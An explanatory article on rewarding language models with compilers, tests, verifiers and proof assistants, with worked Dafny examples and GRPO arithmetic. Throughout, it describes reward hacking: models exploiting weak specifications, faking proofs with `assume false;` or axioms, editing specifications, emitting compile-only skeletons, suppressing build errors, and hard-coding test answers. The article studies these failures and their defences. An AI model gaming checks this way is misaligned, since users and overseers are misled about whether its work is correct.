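# Compilers and verifiers as a reward for language models: what they improve and what they guarantee

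## How a compiler or verifier checks a model's output, and how the result becomes a reward

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, having learned from a large body of text which token is likely to come next. When the text is a computer program or a mathematical proof, software can check whether it meets some standard, without a human judge. A compiler rejects a program that breaks the rules of its language, and a proof checker rejects a proof with a gap in it. Any program that automatically accepts or rejects output in this way is a checker.

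When a language model answers a question, researchers can use a checker to reject bad answers or help fix them. During training, they can reward the model for answers the checker accepts and use that reward to update the model. Checkers are appealing because they can run at any time, apply the same standard to every answer and don't need people to label examples. Whether using them makes models more reliable, and how much a user can conclude from an accepted answer, depends first on what the checker examines.

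### The kinds of checker

The weakest checker is a parser, which tests only whether a text fits the grammar of its language. Brackets must close, and keywords must appear where the grammar allows. A meaningless program passes if it is well formed, and so does an empty one. In *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write Python that compiles. In place of a compiler, they used codeop, a standard Python module that does little more than parse, and they noted that a string of blank spaces counts as a success.

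A type checker, which in languages such as Java is part of the compiler, determines what kind of value each expression has and rejects operations that kind of value does not support. *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (Jain, Adiole and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a line of Java that calls `append` on a variable whose type has no such operation. The line is syntactically valid, but the compiler rejects it and reports the call as the error. This analysis is static, meaning that it does not run the program, and it can also find variables that the program reads before giving them a value. It does not check whether the program does the assigned task. One exercise in the paper is to print "bust" if three integers add up to 22 or more and "win" otherwise, and a program that always prints "win" compiles just as a correct one does.

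A test suite checks a program against its intended behavior. Each test specifies an input and the expected output, and the checker runs the program on that input and compares its output with the expected one. The weakness is that someone has to choose the inputs, and an incorrect program may pass on all of them. For example, if the task is to return the first position of a value in an array, a program that returns the last position will pass every test in which the value occurs only once.

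A program verifier tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification on every input, rather than checking it only on chosen inputs. The user writes the specification, a machine-readable statement of what the program must guarantee. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, while Verus verifies Rust programs and Nagini verifies Python programs. A specification usually consists of preconditions, which the caller must ensure before the program runs, and postconditions, which the program must ensure by the time it finishes. An example in the official Dafny tutorial shows how the two depend on each other. A method takes integers x and y and returns x + y as `more` and x − y as `less`. The verifier rejects the postcondition `less < x < more` because y may be zero or negative, but accepts the same code once the precondition `0 < y` is added. Dafny also checks some properties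 that the user doesn't have to specify, including that the program never divides by zero, never reads outside an array and, apart from loops that the programmer specially marks, always stops.

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (until recently Coq) require more of the author, who writes a formal statement of the theorem in the proof language and then a proof, usually as a series of commands that transform the goal until nothing remains to prove. The commands build a complete proof object, and a small component called the kernel checks that every step in it follows the basic rules of the logic. If the kernel is sound, mistakes in the much larger body of software around it cannot let a false theorem through. Dafny has no comparable kernel, so its users have to trust both the translation of the program into logic and the solver that does the proving.

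An automated verifier and a proof assistant can both cover every input, so it would be a little misleading to call the proof assistant simply the stronger of the two. Tan (2026), in the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes a trade-off in which automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express, while interactive proof is slower but allows a wider range of mathematical reasoning.

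### A verified program, line by line

The method `Find` solves the first-position task. It returns the length of the array a if the value x does not occur in it. The method is lightly adapted from an illustration in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In Dafny, `:=` assigns a value, `==>` means "implies", and array positions start at 0.

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int)
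  returns (i: int)
  // specification
  ensures 0 <= i <= a.Length                        // result in range
  ensures i < a.Length ==> a[i] == x                // x found there
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] != x      // and nowhere earlier
{
  i := 0;                                           // implementation begins
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length                    // proof annotation
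    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] != x  // proof annotation
  {
    if a[i] == x { return i; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The three `ensures` clauses are the specification. The first requires the result to be from 0 to the length of the array. The second requires x to be at the returned position, unless that position equals the array's length. The third requires that x not appear before the returned position, so a program that returns the last position of x would violate it.

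The implementation is the part that runs, which consists of the starting value, the loop, the comparison and the increment. The two `invariant` lines are proof annotations and do not affect what the program does. The verifier needs them because a loop may run any number of times, so it cannot check every pass separately. Instead, it checks a single arbitrary pass and assumes about the earlier passes only what the invariants state.

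The verifier derives proof obligations from the three parts together. These are the separate logical claims it must prove before it accepts the program. Ma and colleagues sort them into five kinds, and `Find` produces four of the five.

| Kind of obligation | What it requires of `Find` | Why the claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| Loop invariant | Both invariants are true before the loop starts, and each pass keeps them true | At i = 0 there are no earlier elements; a pass that continues has just found that `a[i]` differs from x |
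| Safety | `a[i]` never reads outside the array | The first invariant gives 0 ≤ i, and the loop condition gives i < `a.Length` |
| Postcondition | The `ensures` clauses are true at both exits | At the early return `a[i]` equals x; at the end of the loop i equals the length, so the second clause demands nothing |
| Termination | The loop stops | `a.Length - i` shrinks by one on each pass and cannot fall below 0 |
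| Precondition | Nothing | `Find` calls no other method |

Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language, Boogie. A further step then generates logical formulas from the Boogie code for Z3, an SMT solver (a program that searches for values that would make a formula about integers, arrays and the like true). The course notes *Lecture 25* call the underlying technique weakest preconditions. The tool takes what must be true after a statement and computes the least that must be true before it. For the statement `i := i + 1` and the first invariant, the result is `0 <= i + 1 <= a.Length`, which follows from the old invariant and the loop condition. The solver confirms this by searching for values of `i` and `a.Length` that satisfy the old invariant and the loop condition but violate the result, and proving that none exist.

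A rejection is harder to interpret than an acceptance because a verifier can reject a correct program whose proof is incomplete. Deleting the second invariant from `Find` doesn't change how the program behaves, but it leaves the solver with no information about the elements before position i, so the third `ensures` clause fails. According to the Dafny tutorial, it can be difficult to tell this case from a real mismatch between code and specification. A model rewarded by a verifier therefore has to learn both programming and proving, and can lose the reward by failing at either.

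### Filtering, repair and reward

The simplest way to use a verdict is to have the model write many candidates and keep one that passes. If each attempt independently has a one per cent chance of passing, a hundred attempts will include at least one pass about 63 per cent of the time. The survey *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (2023) cites AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, as a model that uses unit tests to select among samples without learning from them. Filtering can also work well in proof search, where one valid proof is enough. Tan recounts that the theorem-proving model Goedel-Prover made up to 25,600 attempts at its hardest problems.

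The second use is to return the checker's error messages to the model so it can try again. Ma and colleagues give an example in which a model had to annotate a method that reports whether a key occurs exactly once in an array. The model first asserted that the running count of matches never exceeds one. The verifier reported that the loop did not maintain this invariant and gave the line. The model replaced the claim with one relating the method's returned flag to the count, which removed the invariant errors, but the postcondition still failed. On the third attempt it added two assertions after the loop. The first one failed, which showed that the verifier had not established that the part of the array before position i is the whole array once i equals the length. The model stated that equality on the fourth attempt, and the program passed with its executable code unchanged from the first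 attempt.

Neither use changes the model or makes it better at the next problem, whereas training with the checker's result as a reward does change it. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters in whatever direction improves a score, which requires the score to change smoothly as the parameters change. A compiler's verdict is either yes or no, with nothing in between. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by keeping the checker outside the calculation that adjusts the parameters. The model writes some outputs, the checker scores them, and the training procedure raises the probability of the tokens in outputs that scored well and lowers it for those in outputs that scored badly.

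*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of a family of open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which an automatic check supplies the score. The model earns a fixed reward if the check finds its answer correct and nothing otherwise. The objective is this reward minus a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its state before RLVR began. The penalty discourages the model from producing strange text that happens to satisfy the checker.

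A raw reward says little by itself, because a pass on an easy problem and a pass on a hard one look alike. The training procedure needs a baseline, an estimate of how well the model usually does on the problem in hand. The older method PPO trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to supply that estimate. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it. The model attempts each problem several times, and the method scores each attempt against the others in its group. The score, or advantage, of attempt i is

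A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r_i is the attempt's own reward and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Every token in the attempt receives this same advantage.

If one of eight attempts passes and earns 1 while the other seven fail and earn 0, the group's mean reward is 0.125 and its standard deviation is about 0.331. The pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure gets (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about −0.38. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation gives +2.47 and −0.35.) If seven attempts pass instead, each pass gets only +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. Changing the reward for a pass to 10, or for a failure to −1, gives the same advantages, because they depend only on how rare a pass is within the group.

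If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (The standard deviation is also zero, so practical code adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The same happens if all eight pass. At a pass rate of one per cent, about 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no pass at all. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, which would reduce that figure to roughly 53 per cent but require eight times as many attempts per group. Groups without a pass are a serious problem for formally verified code, where an untrained model may almost never produce a program together with a complete proof.

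One remedy is a graded reward, which gives partial credit. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave a reward of −1.0 to a program that did not compile, −0.6 to one that crashed, −0.3 to one that failed a test and +1.0 to one that passed them all. *CodeRL* did not use GRPO, but the same scale could be applied there. A group with four compile errors and four failed tests would have a mean reward of −0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.35, so the normalized rewards would be −1 for the compile errors and +1 for the failed tests. The model therefore learns something about compiling from a group with no correct program. However, it is also encouraged to write wrong programs, which is a risk with any partial credit. Ma and colleagues grade by the share of proof obligations that a program discharges.

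Expert iteration is a simpler way to learn from verdicts. It samples many attempts, keeps those the checker accepts, retrains the model on them as correct examples, and repeats with the improved model. It discards rejected attempts, so the model learns nothing directly from its mistakes.

### From compiler feedback to RLVR

CompCoder, which Wang and colleagues described in March 2022, gave the model a reward of +1 if its Python compiled and −1 if it did not. The system also used a discriminator, which learned to predict which candidate would compile. The share of outputs that compiled rose from 44.18 to 89.18 per cent on average when the model completed a piece of code, and from 70.3 to 96.2 per cent when it worked from a description in English. The other measure was textual similarity to a reference program. Neither measure involved running the code, so the results don't show how many programs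 did what they were meant to do. Wang and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning is good at exploiting a compiler that accepts blank text or an already complete program, so they added a penalty for drifting from the original model and counted blank outputs as failures.

Four months later, *CodeRL* based the reward on unit tests instead. *RLTF* (2023) made more use of error messages. It distinguished syntax errors from timeouts and other faults and, where it could, penalised the lines that caused the error.

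Jain and colleagues objected that most existing code has no tests, so they went back to using the compiler. Their method, RLCF, truncates a faulty program at the first compilation error and applies the penalty there. Programs that compile go to a second language model, which compares each one with a reference solution and tries to identify which one the first model wrote. The second model was necessary because, with the compiler as the only source of reward, the trained model produced code that passed every static check but made no sense.

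Papers in this literature use the phrase "compiler feedback" loosely. *StepCoder* (2024) has it in its subtitle but defines success as passing unit tests. A reported gain from compiler feedback may therefore come from rewarding code that compiles or from rewarding code that passes unit tests.

By the time *Tulu 3* gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) its name in November 2024, the idea had spread well beyond code. *Tulu 3* used PPO and about 30,000 prompts, drawn from mathematics problems with known answers and from instructions that a short program could check, and credited the use of code execution to others. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller model improved from 84.3 to 87.6 per cent, while the larger one stayed at 93.5. More recent papers, such as *DéjàQ* (2026), routinely count test suites for code as verifiable rewards. Proof assistants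 were first used in training for mathematics, where systems such as AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover learned from Lean's checks of their proofs. Program verifiers were adopted more slowly. In 2026, Ma and colleagues still found that nearly all work pairing language models with program verifiers used the verifiers only for filtering, search and repair, without changing the model's parameters.

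## What a passed check proves in logic, and what it leaves open

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a program that violates the accompanying specification. Any program that a sound verifier accepts therefore meets that specification on every input the preconditions allow. The program may still fail to do what the user intended, because the verifier checks only the written specification. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, make the same distinction for Lean, whose kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement but not that the statement expresses the original problem.

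### From a pass to correct software

Suppose that a user gives a model a specification, and the model returns a file containing the specification, a program and a proof, which the verifier accepts. Five conditions have to hold before the user can conclude that the software is correct as intended. Each allows one more step:

1. The checker is sound, so the program meets the specification in the file, provided that everything the file assumes is true.
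2. The file assumes nothing that it ought to prove, so the program meets the specification without that proviso.
3. The specification in the file is the one the user supplied, so the program meets the user's specification.
4. The user's specification is faithful, so a program that meets it does what the user meant.
5. The code that runs is the code the verifier checked, so the software in use does what the user meant.

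Soundness depends on the whole trusted base, and checkers have bugs. Users can also enlarge the trusted base without noticing. For example, Lean's `native_decide` command proves a claim by compiling a computation and running it, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the user must then trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

The easiest way to get a pass without a proof is to use a language feature that lets a claim go unproved. In Dafny, the line `assume false;` makes the verifier accept a contradiction as true. Everything follows from a contradiction, so every proof obligation after that line succeeds. In Lean, a file can declare the theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it by citing that axiom. Ma and colleagues therefore scan each submission for unchecked assumptions, axioms, unfinished proofs and directives that exempt part of a program from verification. The workflow in *LLM-Assisted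 Verification in Dafny* (2026) includes a similar audit of the final proof.

A model that can edit the whole file can also edit the specification. It might delete a postcondition, or add a precondition such as `a.Length == 0`, which restricts `Find` to empty arrays. Ma and colleagues extract the specification from the submitted program and require it to match the original exactly, so they don't have to judge whether a change is harmless.

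No tool can compare a specification with an intention in this way, because the user has not written the intention in a form that a tool can read. Tan observes that if a specification is subtly wrong or incomplete, the proof does not matter and the bug survives. The written specification only has to be at least as strict as the intended one, though. If it is too strict, the verifier will reject some programs the user would have accepted. The dangerous errors are those that make it too weak. In the extreme case, the preconditions contradict each other, so no input satisfies them and every program meets the specification.

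A proof may also concern something other than the code that runs. In SWE-Proof, a benchmark that Ma and colleagues use, each task comes from a real Python project, and Nagini verifies a small separate program that captures the required behavior. Only tests check the patch, which is the change to the project. When training on this combined task began, 76.1 per cent of attempts on held-out problems contained a fully verified Nagini program, but only 59.6 per cent contained a patch that passed the tests. In at least 16.5 per cent of attempts, the model completed its proof without producing a patch that passed the tests. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the evaluators verify a component in Dafny, compile the same source to Java and run the result. The compiler from Dafny to Java is still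 part of the trusted base.

### A specification with one clause missing

Together, the three `ensures` clauses of `Find` allow exactly one result for any given array and x. But if someone deletes the third clause, which rules out an earlier occurrence of x, the method still passes when its entire body is this one line:

```
i := a.Length;
```

The result is in the permitted range, and the second clause holds because it requires x to be at position i only when i is less than the length, which never happens. The program finds nothing on any input, yet it is much easier to verify than a real search because it has no loop and so needs no invariants. Tan saw models learn to exploit weak specifications during training.

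The gap can be harder to see than a missing clause. All three postconditions describe the array when the method returns. This is safe in `Find` because Dafny does not let a method write to an existing array unless its specification has a `modifies` clause. If the specification included `modifies a`, a program could write x into position 0 of any nonempty array, return 0 and satisfy all three postconditions.

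A compile check tests a program against the rules of the language instead of a specification. A Java version of `Find` containing only `return a.length;` compiles, because the rules require only that it return an integer. Apart from the types in the method's heading, these rules are the same for every task, so a pass is no evidence that the program does the given task.

A test suite specifies what a program should do on a finite list of inputs. Suppose the tests for `Find` search the array [3, 5, 7] for 5, 4 and 3, and expect 1, 3 and 0. A pass proves only that the program returns those numbers in those three cases, so a program that hard-codes the three answers also passes. Random tests support a broader, statistical conclusion. A program that fails on more than 1 per cent of inputs has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent random tests. A program that passes may still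 fail on the inputs that matter, and the calculation no longer applies if someone picked the program out of thousands because it passed those same tests.

### What specifications usually omit

Even the full specification of `Find` constrains only the number it returns. The termination proof shows that the loop ends but not how soon. A version that rescanned the array from the beginning at every step could meet the same specification. On a million elements, it might make half a trillion comparisons, while `Find` makes at most a million.

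Timing can also leak information, through what security engineers call a side channel. `Find` stops at the first match, so anyone who can time it learns roughly where x is, even if the array is supposed to be secret. A password check that stops at the first wrong character has the same weakness. An ordinary specification relates inputs to outputs and doesn't cover timing.

A proof usually leaves out the environment too. Dafny's proof of `Find` assumes that the machine has enough memory, that no other process changes the array during the search, and that the operating system and hardware work properly. Engineers can specify and verify some of these conditions, but each requires its own model of the machine.

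### Why checkers reject correct programs

A sound verifier, one that never accepts an incorrect program, must also reject some correct programs if it always gives an answer. For any program Q, we can build a program that runs Q, ignores the result and then runs the body of `Find`. Dafny requires termination, so this combined program is correct exactly when Q halts. A verifier that always answered, and accepted all and only the correct programs, could therefore determine whether any program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

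Proof annotations make the task easier, but the formulas that reach the solver may still contain products of unknown integers or claims about every element of an array. No procedure can decide all such formulas, so the solver may run out of time before it finds an answer. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* sets the time limit at 120 seconds. A valid proof can also fail because the solver has too many irrelevant facts to consider, and *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* mentions restructuring proofs to reduce that burden. Lean has less trouble because checking a finished proof is mechanical, but the model has to find the proof first.

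Simpler checkers also reject some correct work. Java's compiler rejects a program that assigns a variable under one condition and reads it later under the same condition, because its analysis does not detect that the variable is always assigned before it is read. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics answer checker that expects 1/3 and marks 12/36 wrong.

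### The checker as a noisy reward

The relevant measure for training is how often the checker's verdict differs from the one the user would give. A false positive is an incorrect output that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a correct output that it rejects. The one-line `Find` above is a false positive in this sense, although it does meet its specification.

Let p be the model's chance of producing a correct output, a the false-positive rate among incorrect outputs, and b the false-negative rate among correct ones. Suppose that neither rate depends on the particular output. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the expected reward is

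(1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p.

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the expected reward is 0.1 + 0.7p, so raising correctness by ten percentage points raises the expected reward by only 0.07. The factor 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index and write as J, is positive when correct outputs pass more often than incorrect ones. If J is zero, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if J is negative, training favors wrong answers.

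Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* that, under GRPO, the average advantage of a correct output exceeds that of an incorrect one by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. For the rates above and p = 0.3, the difference is 1.51, compared with 2.18 for a perfect checker, so the push toward correct answers is about 69 per cent as strong. They also added random errors to the rewards for Python tasks. A three-billion-parameter model improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative.

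False positives can do more damage than false negatives at the same J. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, compares results from that experiment at J = 0.3. The model scored 20.8 with clean rewards, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, and 14.6 when most were false positives. One possible reason is that when correct answers are rare, false positives make up most of the passes and increase σ, which lowers J/σ. At p = 0.05, the difference in advantage is 0.94 with a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, but 0.62 with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1.

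In the mathematical model, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect checker. This may not hold in practice. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes training two small models on school mathematics with artificial errors in the reward, and the loss of accuracy persisted even with many more attempts per problem. Gupta and Joshi point out that the prediction also omits the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model. With that penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends on J.

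If the error rates are known, the training procedure can correct for them. The backward correction of Cai and colleagues replaces the reward r with (r − a)/(1 − a − b), which has an expected value of 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the corrected reward is about 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a failure. As J approaches zero, these values become very large and the updates become erratic. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it because rescaling all the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adds an estimate of the true variance so that the updates also have the right size. The forward correction of Cai and colleagues adjusts the update itself and needs only the false-negative rate. They estimate that rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers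 that the rule-based checker rejected.

### Errors that depend on the output

These calculations assume that every wrong output is equally likely to pass, which is rarely true of a real checker. Under the weakened specification, a program that returns the array's length always passes, while one that returns a random position nearly always fails. If a model writes the length-returning program in one of eight attempts and fails in the other seven, GRPO gives that program an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would give a correct search. The model then writes it more often. Once all eight attempts use it, every advantage is zero, so the reward does nothing to move the model back to searching the array.

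*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward hackable if it gives some policy, or way of choosing outputs, a higher expected reward than another policy whose expected true reward is higher. A checker is hackable in this sense if it accepts even one incorrect program that the model can produce. Suppose one policy writes a correct, accepted program 90 per cent of the time and an incorrect, rejected one otherwise, while another always writes a program that returns the array's length, which the checker wrongly accepts. The first policy's expected reward from the checker is 0.9 and the second's is 1, but their true success rates are 0.9 and 0.

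They also proved that when a policy may choose at random, the only unhackable proxies are constant ones and those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. In their example, a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom. If the robot follows a fixed plan, the proxy never scores a worse plan above a better one, but it can when the robot chooses at random. Cleaning the attic and kitchen every day is worth 2 to the owner and 1 under the proxy. Cleaning the attic and bedroom on a random 60 per cent of days, and nothing on the others, is worth 1.2 under both, so the proxy ranks this worse policy higher. Checker errors that occur at fixed rates do not cause this problem when J is positive, because a + Jp then always increases with p and so ranks policies correctly.

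The theorem is easy to overinterpret, because a language model cannot carry out every possible policy. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition is also so strict that even a sound verifier with a faithful specification counts as hackable. Such a verifier may rank a model that writes correct programs without proofs below one that programs worse but can prove half of its work. This failure is much milder, though, because without false positives the share of correct programs is always at least the share that pass.

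Whether a model learns to exploit a false positive depends on what it already tends to write. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, a task where the researchers could always compute the right answer, and built various errors into the checker. With an accurate checker, the average reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.9. Moderate random errors mainly delayed improvement. When the checker accepted any response containing "Certainly", the models mostly kept reasoning correctly but stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", they learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The outcomes differed because responses containing "python" had tended to be worse than average from the start. If such a word was both harmful and rare, the models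 usually stopped writing it before they learned to exploit it.

The overall error rate did not predict the result. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept answers within a set distance of the correct one. When it accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer, the range of wrong answers that could pass was halved, but the final results were worse. Systematic false negatives were less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

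Weak test suites do not always lead to this kind of exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that false positives from existing suites did not become more common on average during training, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

### Selecting from many samples

False positives matter even when the checker isn't used for training. Suppose that 2 per cent of a model's samples are correct, that all of these pass, and that 1 per cent of the wrong ones pass as well. Of 10,000 samples, the checker accepts 200 correct ones and 98 wrong ones, so about 67 per cent of the accepted samples are correct. That is far more than 2 per cent, but far less than the 99 per cent a user might expect from a 1 per cent false positive rate. On a harder problem, where only one sample in a thousand is correct, the same checker would accept about ten wrong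 samples for each correct one, so expert iteration would train the model mostly on mistakes.

Resampling until an answer passes does not improve these proportions. In the first example, getting an accepted sample takes about 34 attempts on average, and that sample is still wrong a third of the time. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that false positives limit accuracy no matter how many samples are drawn. When they penalized wrong accepted answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

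A second check helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. If each check wrongly accepts 1 per cent of incorrect samples at random, requiring two passes raises the share of accepted samples that are correct from 67 to 99.5 per cent. If the same incorrect programs pass every time, as they do when a test suite lacks the relevant input, running the suite again changes nothing. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives both cases and shows that extra checks may bring much smaller gains when the error rate varies between candidates.

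Researchers have to measure the error rates for these formulas, and how often specifications are unfaithful and proofs rest on assumptions, because theory cannot supply these figures. The results differ widely between checkers. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, a rule-based checker for mathematics answers rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The original tests for a set of Python exercises, by contrast, accepted wrong programs. Of one model's programs, 15.3 per cent passed them but failed a larger set of tests, although inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong. Measured rates can also go out of date as models improve. One checker that judged answers without a reference solution caught 68 per cent of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a stronger one.

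## Training experiments that reward compiling or passing tests

Egashira and colleagues deliberately built their faulty checkers. An ordinary compiler has a similar fault because it isn't designed to check whether a program does its task. Jain and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried a compiler as the only source of reward. Later experiments show in more detail what models write under such a reward and how much a better reward changes it.

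### Compiling as the whole reward

In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write web apps in React, a JavaScript library for building user interfaces. The paper is mainly about a variant of GRPO that assigns rewards to individual tokens, but one experiment compares sources of reward for a three-billion-parameter model. In the version that needed the fewest resources, the reward came only from the compiler and a linter, a tool that flags likely mistakes and poor style without running the program.

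The share of apps that compiled rose to about 74 per cent, while their visual quality, which a vision model judged from screenshots, stagnated. The model had learned to write only the skeleton of an app. In the sample that Yang and colleagues print, a page headed "Crop Rotation Planner" has labelled boxes for the number of plots and the number of crops, followed by an unfinished button. Two of the text attributes never close, and a run of words such as "all between all code all code" takes the place of the app's working parts. An app counted as compiling if the tools could convert it to HTML and load it without an error, so this one passed even though the browser showed a blank page.

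Adding a language model as a judge removed the failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each program's source code from 0 to 10 on whether the syntax was valid, whether the program accomplished the task and how good the page was likely to look. Both quality and the compile rate then improved. In the main runs, which also used a judge of screenshots, the same base model's programs compiled more than 90 per cent of the time, so rewarding only compilation wasn't the best way even to get code that compiles. Most configurations were trained only once, so the size of the difference could partly be luck, but luck probably doesn't explain the blank pages.

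Using a model as a judge can also destabilize training. Yang and colleagues had a vision model identify the lines of code responsible for visual defects, and they applied its penalties at full weight. The compile rate ended about 24 percentage points below its peak, partly because the vision model saw the code while it was scoring the screenshot. When it scored the screenshot first and only then looked for the responsible lines, the drop was 2 points.

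Repairing a broken build looks like a better match for a compiler reward, since the compiler raised the original error. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, collected failed builds of C and C++ projects from an internal build system and trained a 30-billion-parameter model to fix them. The model worked as an agent, with up to 50 steps to read and edit files, run commands and recompile. The median project had 1,339 source files, and the median reference repair changed three lines.

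When patches received a reward of 1 for compiling and 0 otherwise, the compile rate rose sharply early on and then fell back. The share of patches that also repaired the code correctly stayed flat or declined slightly. A patch can earn this reward without fixing the fault by commenting out the line that caused the error, replacing a function with an empty stand-in, or returning before execution reaches the faulty code. These are all easier than finding the right three lines among hundreds of thousands.

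Li and colleagues then split the reward in two. A patch earned 0.5 for compiling and another 0.5 if a second language model, Kimi-K2.5, judged it functionally equivalent to the developers' repair. Training with this reward raised the share of correct repairs on 400 held-out tasks from 38.5 to 48.0 per cent. They also continued training from a midway checkpoint with an extra score for each step, which directed the updates toward the useful steps. This version reached 53.0 per cent and cut the average number of steps from 23.5 to 17.0.

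Partial credit for compiling seems to have mattered less than the judge's verdict. A run that dropped partial credit midway and rewarded only patches that passed both checks finished at 47.5 per cent, just two tasks behind. But that run started from a checkpoint already trained with partial credit, so it doesn't show whether the model could have learned without it from the beginning.

Kimi-K2.5 both supplied the reward and scored the results, which might have inflated the measured gains. To check, Li and colleagues asked two people to label 400 compiling patches without seeing the model's verdicts, and a third to settle disagreements. The model's verdict matched the final human label on 360 patches. It accepted 24 patches that the people rejected, including 11 that only suppressed the error message, a shortcut it was meant to stop. Adjusting for these error rates widened the difference between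 the 48.0 and 53.0 per cent runs from 5.0 to 6.2 percentage points.

### Formal statements that only have to type-check

The same problem arises in autoformalization, the translation of a claim from ordinary language into a formal statement in a proof language. Lean can check that a statement is well formed and that its types match, but not that it expresses the original claim.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, included a training environment of this kind. A seven-billion-parameter model had to translate theorems from ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics, and the task reward depended only on whether Lean accepted the syntax of the result. This line earns the full reward on every problem:

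```
theorem foo : True := trivial
```

Lean will accept a proof that "true" is true, even if that statement has nothing to do with the text being translated. When Lean's acceptance was the only reward, the model increasingly wrote statements that Lean accepted but that a judge model found unfaithful to the original. This result depends on the judge's accuracy because, as Anwar and colleagues acknowledge, no way of checking a translation is both easy to run and fully reliable.

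The environment follows the design in *FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which bases the reward on Lean's syntax check and a language model's comparison of the translation with the original statement. *FormaRL* used GRPO and only 859 problems, without reference translations. First-attempt accuracy rose from 4.04 to 26.15 per cent on ProofNet, and from 2.4 to 9.6 per cent on a new set of undergraduate proof problems. These gains are large but start from a very low base, and the trained model still got about three in four ProofNet translations wrong.

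### Why trivial output earns more

Under a compile reward, a blank page earns more on average than a working app, because both earn 1 if they compile and the blank page compiles more often. Suppose each line a model writes has a 1 per cent chance of causing a compile error, independently of the others. A 200-line app then compiles about 13 per cent of the time, and a 10-line skeleton about 90 per cent. If half the attempts at a problem are full apps and half are skeletons, GRPO gives the skeletons an average advantage of roughly +0.77 and the full apps roughly −0.77. Training therefore pushes the model away from attempting the task.

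The same reasoning explains why a judge helps. It doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it reliably gives trivial output a low score. Rules that block one trivial answer at a time are less effective. CompCoder's rule against blank text, for example, would not block a skeleton with a heading and two input boxes.

Compilation is still useful as part of a reward. Code that doesn't compile is certainly wrong, so the check is informative as long as many attempts fail it. It also takes almost no compute, and Yang and colleagues recommend always keeping it alongside a judge. But when most attempts compile, the check no longer separates good attempts from bad ones, and the easiest way to collect the remaining reward is to write less.

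### Passing tests as the reward

An empty program can't earn a reward for passing tests, because tests check what a program does. *CodeRL* introduced tests as a reward in 2022, and *RLEF* (2024) extended the method to repeated attempts at competitive programming problems. The model wrote a program, received error messages and test results, and tried again. The reward was binary and depended on whether the final program passed a set of held-out tests. Holding out these tests makes it harder for the model to earn the reward by hard-coding answers it has seen. The training made the model better at using feedback from one attempt to the next.

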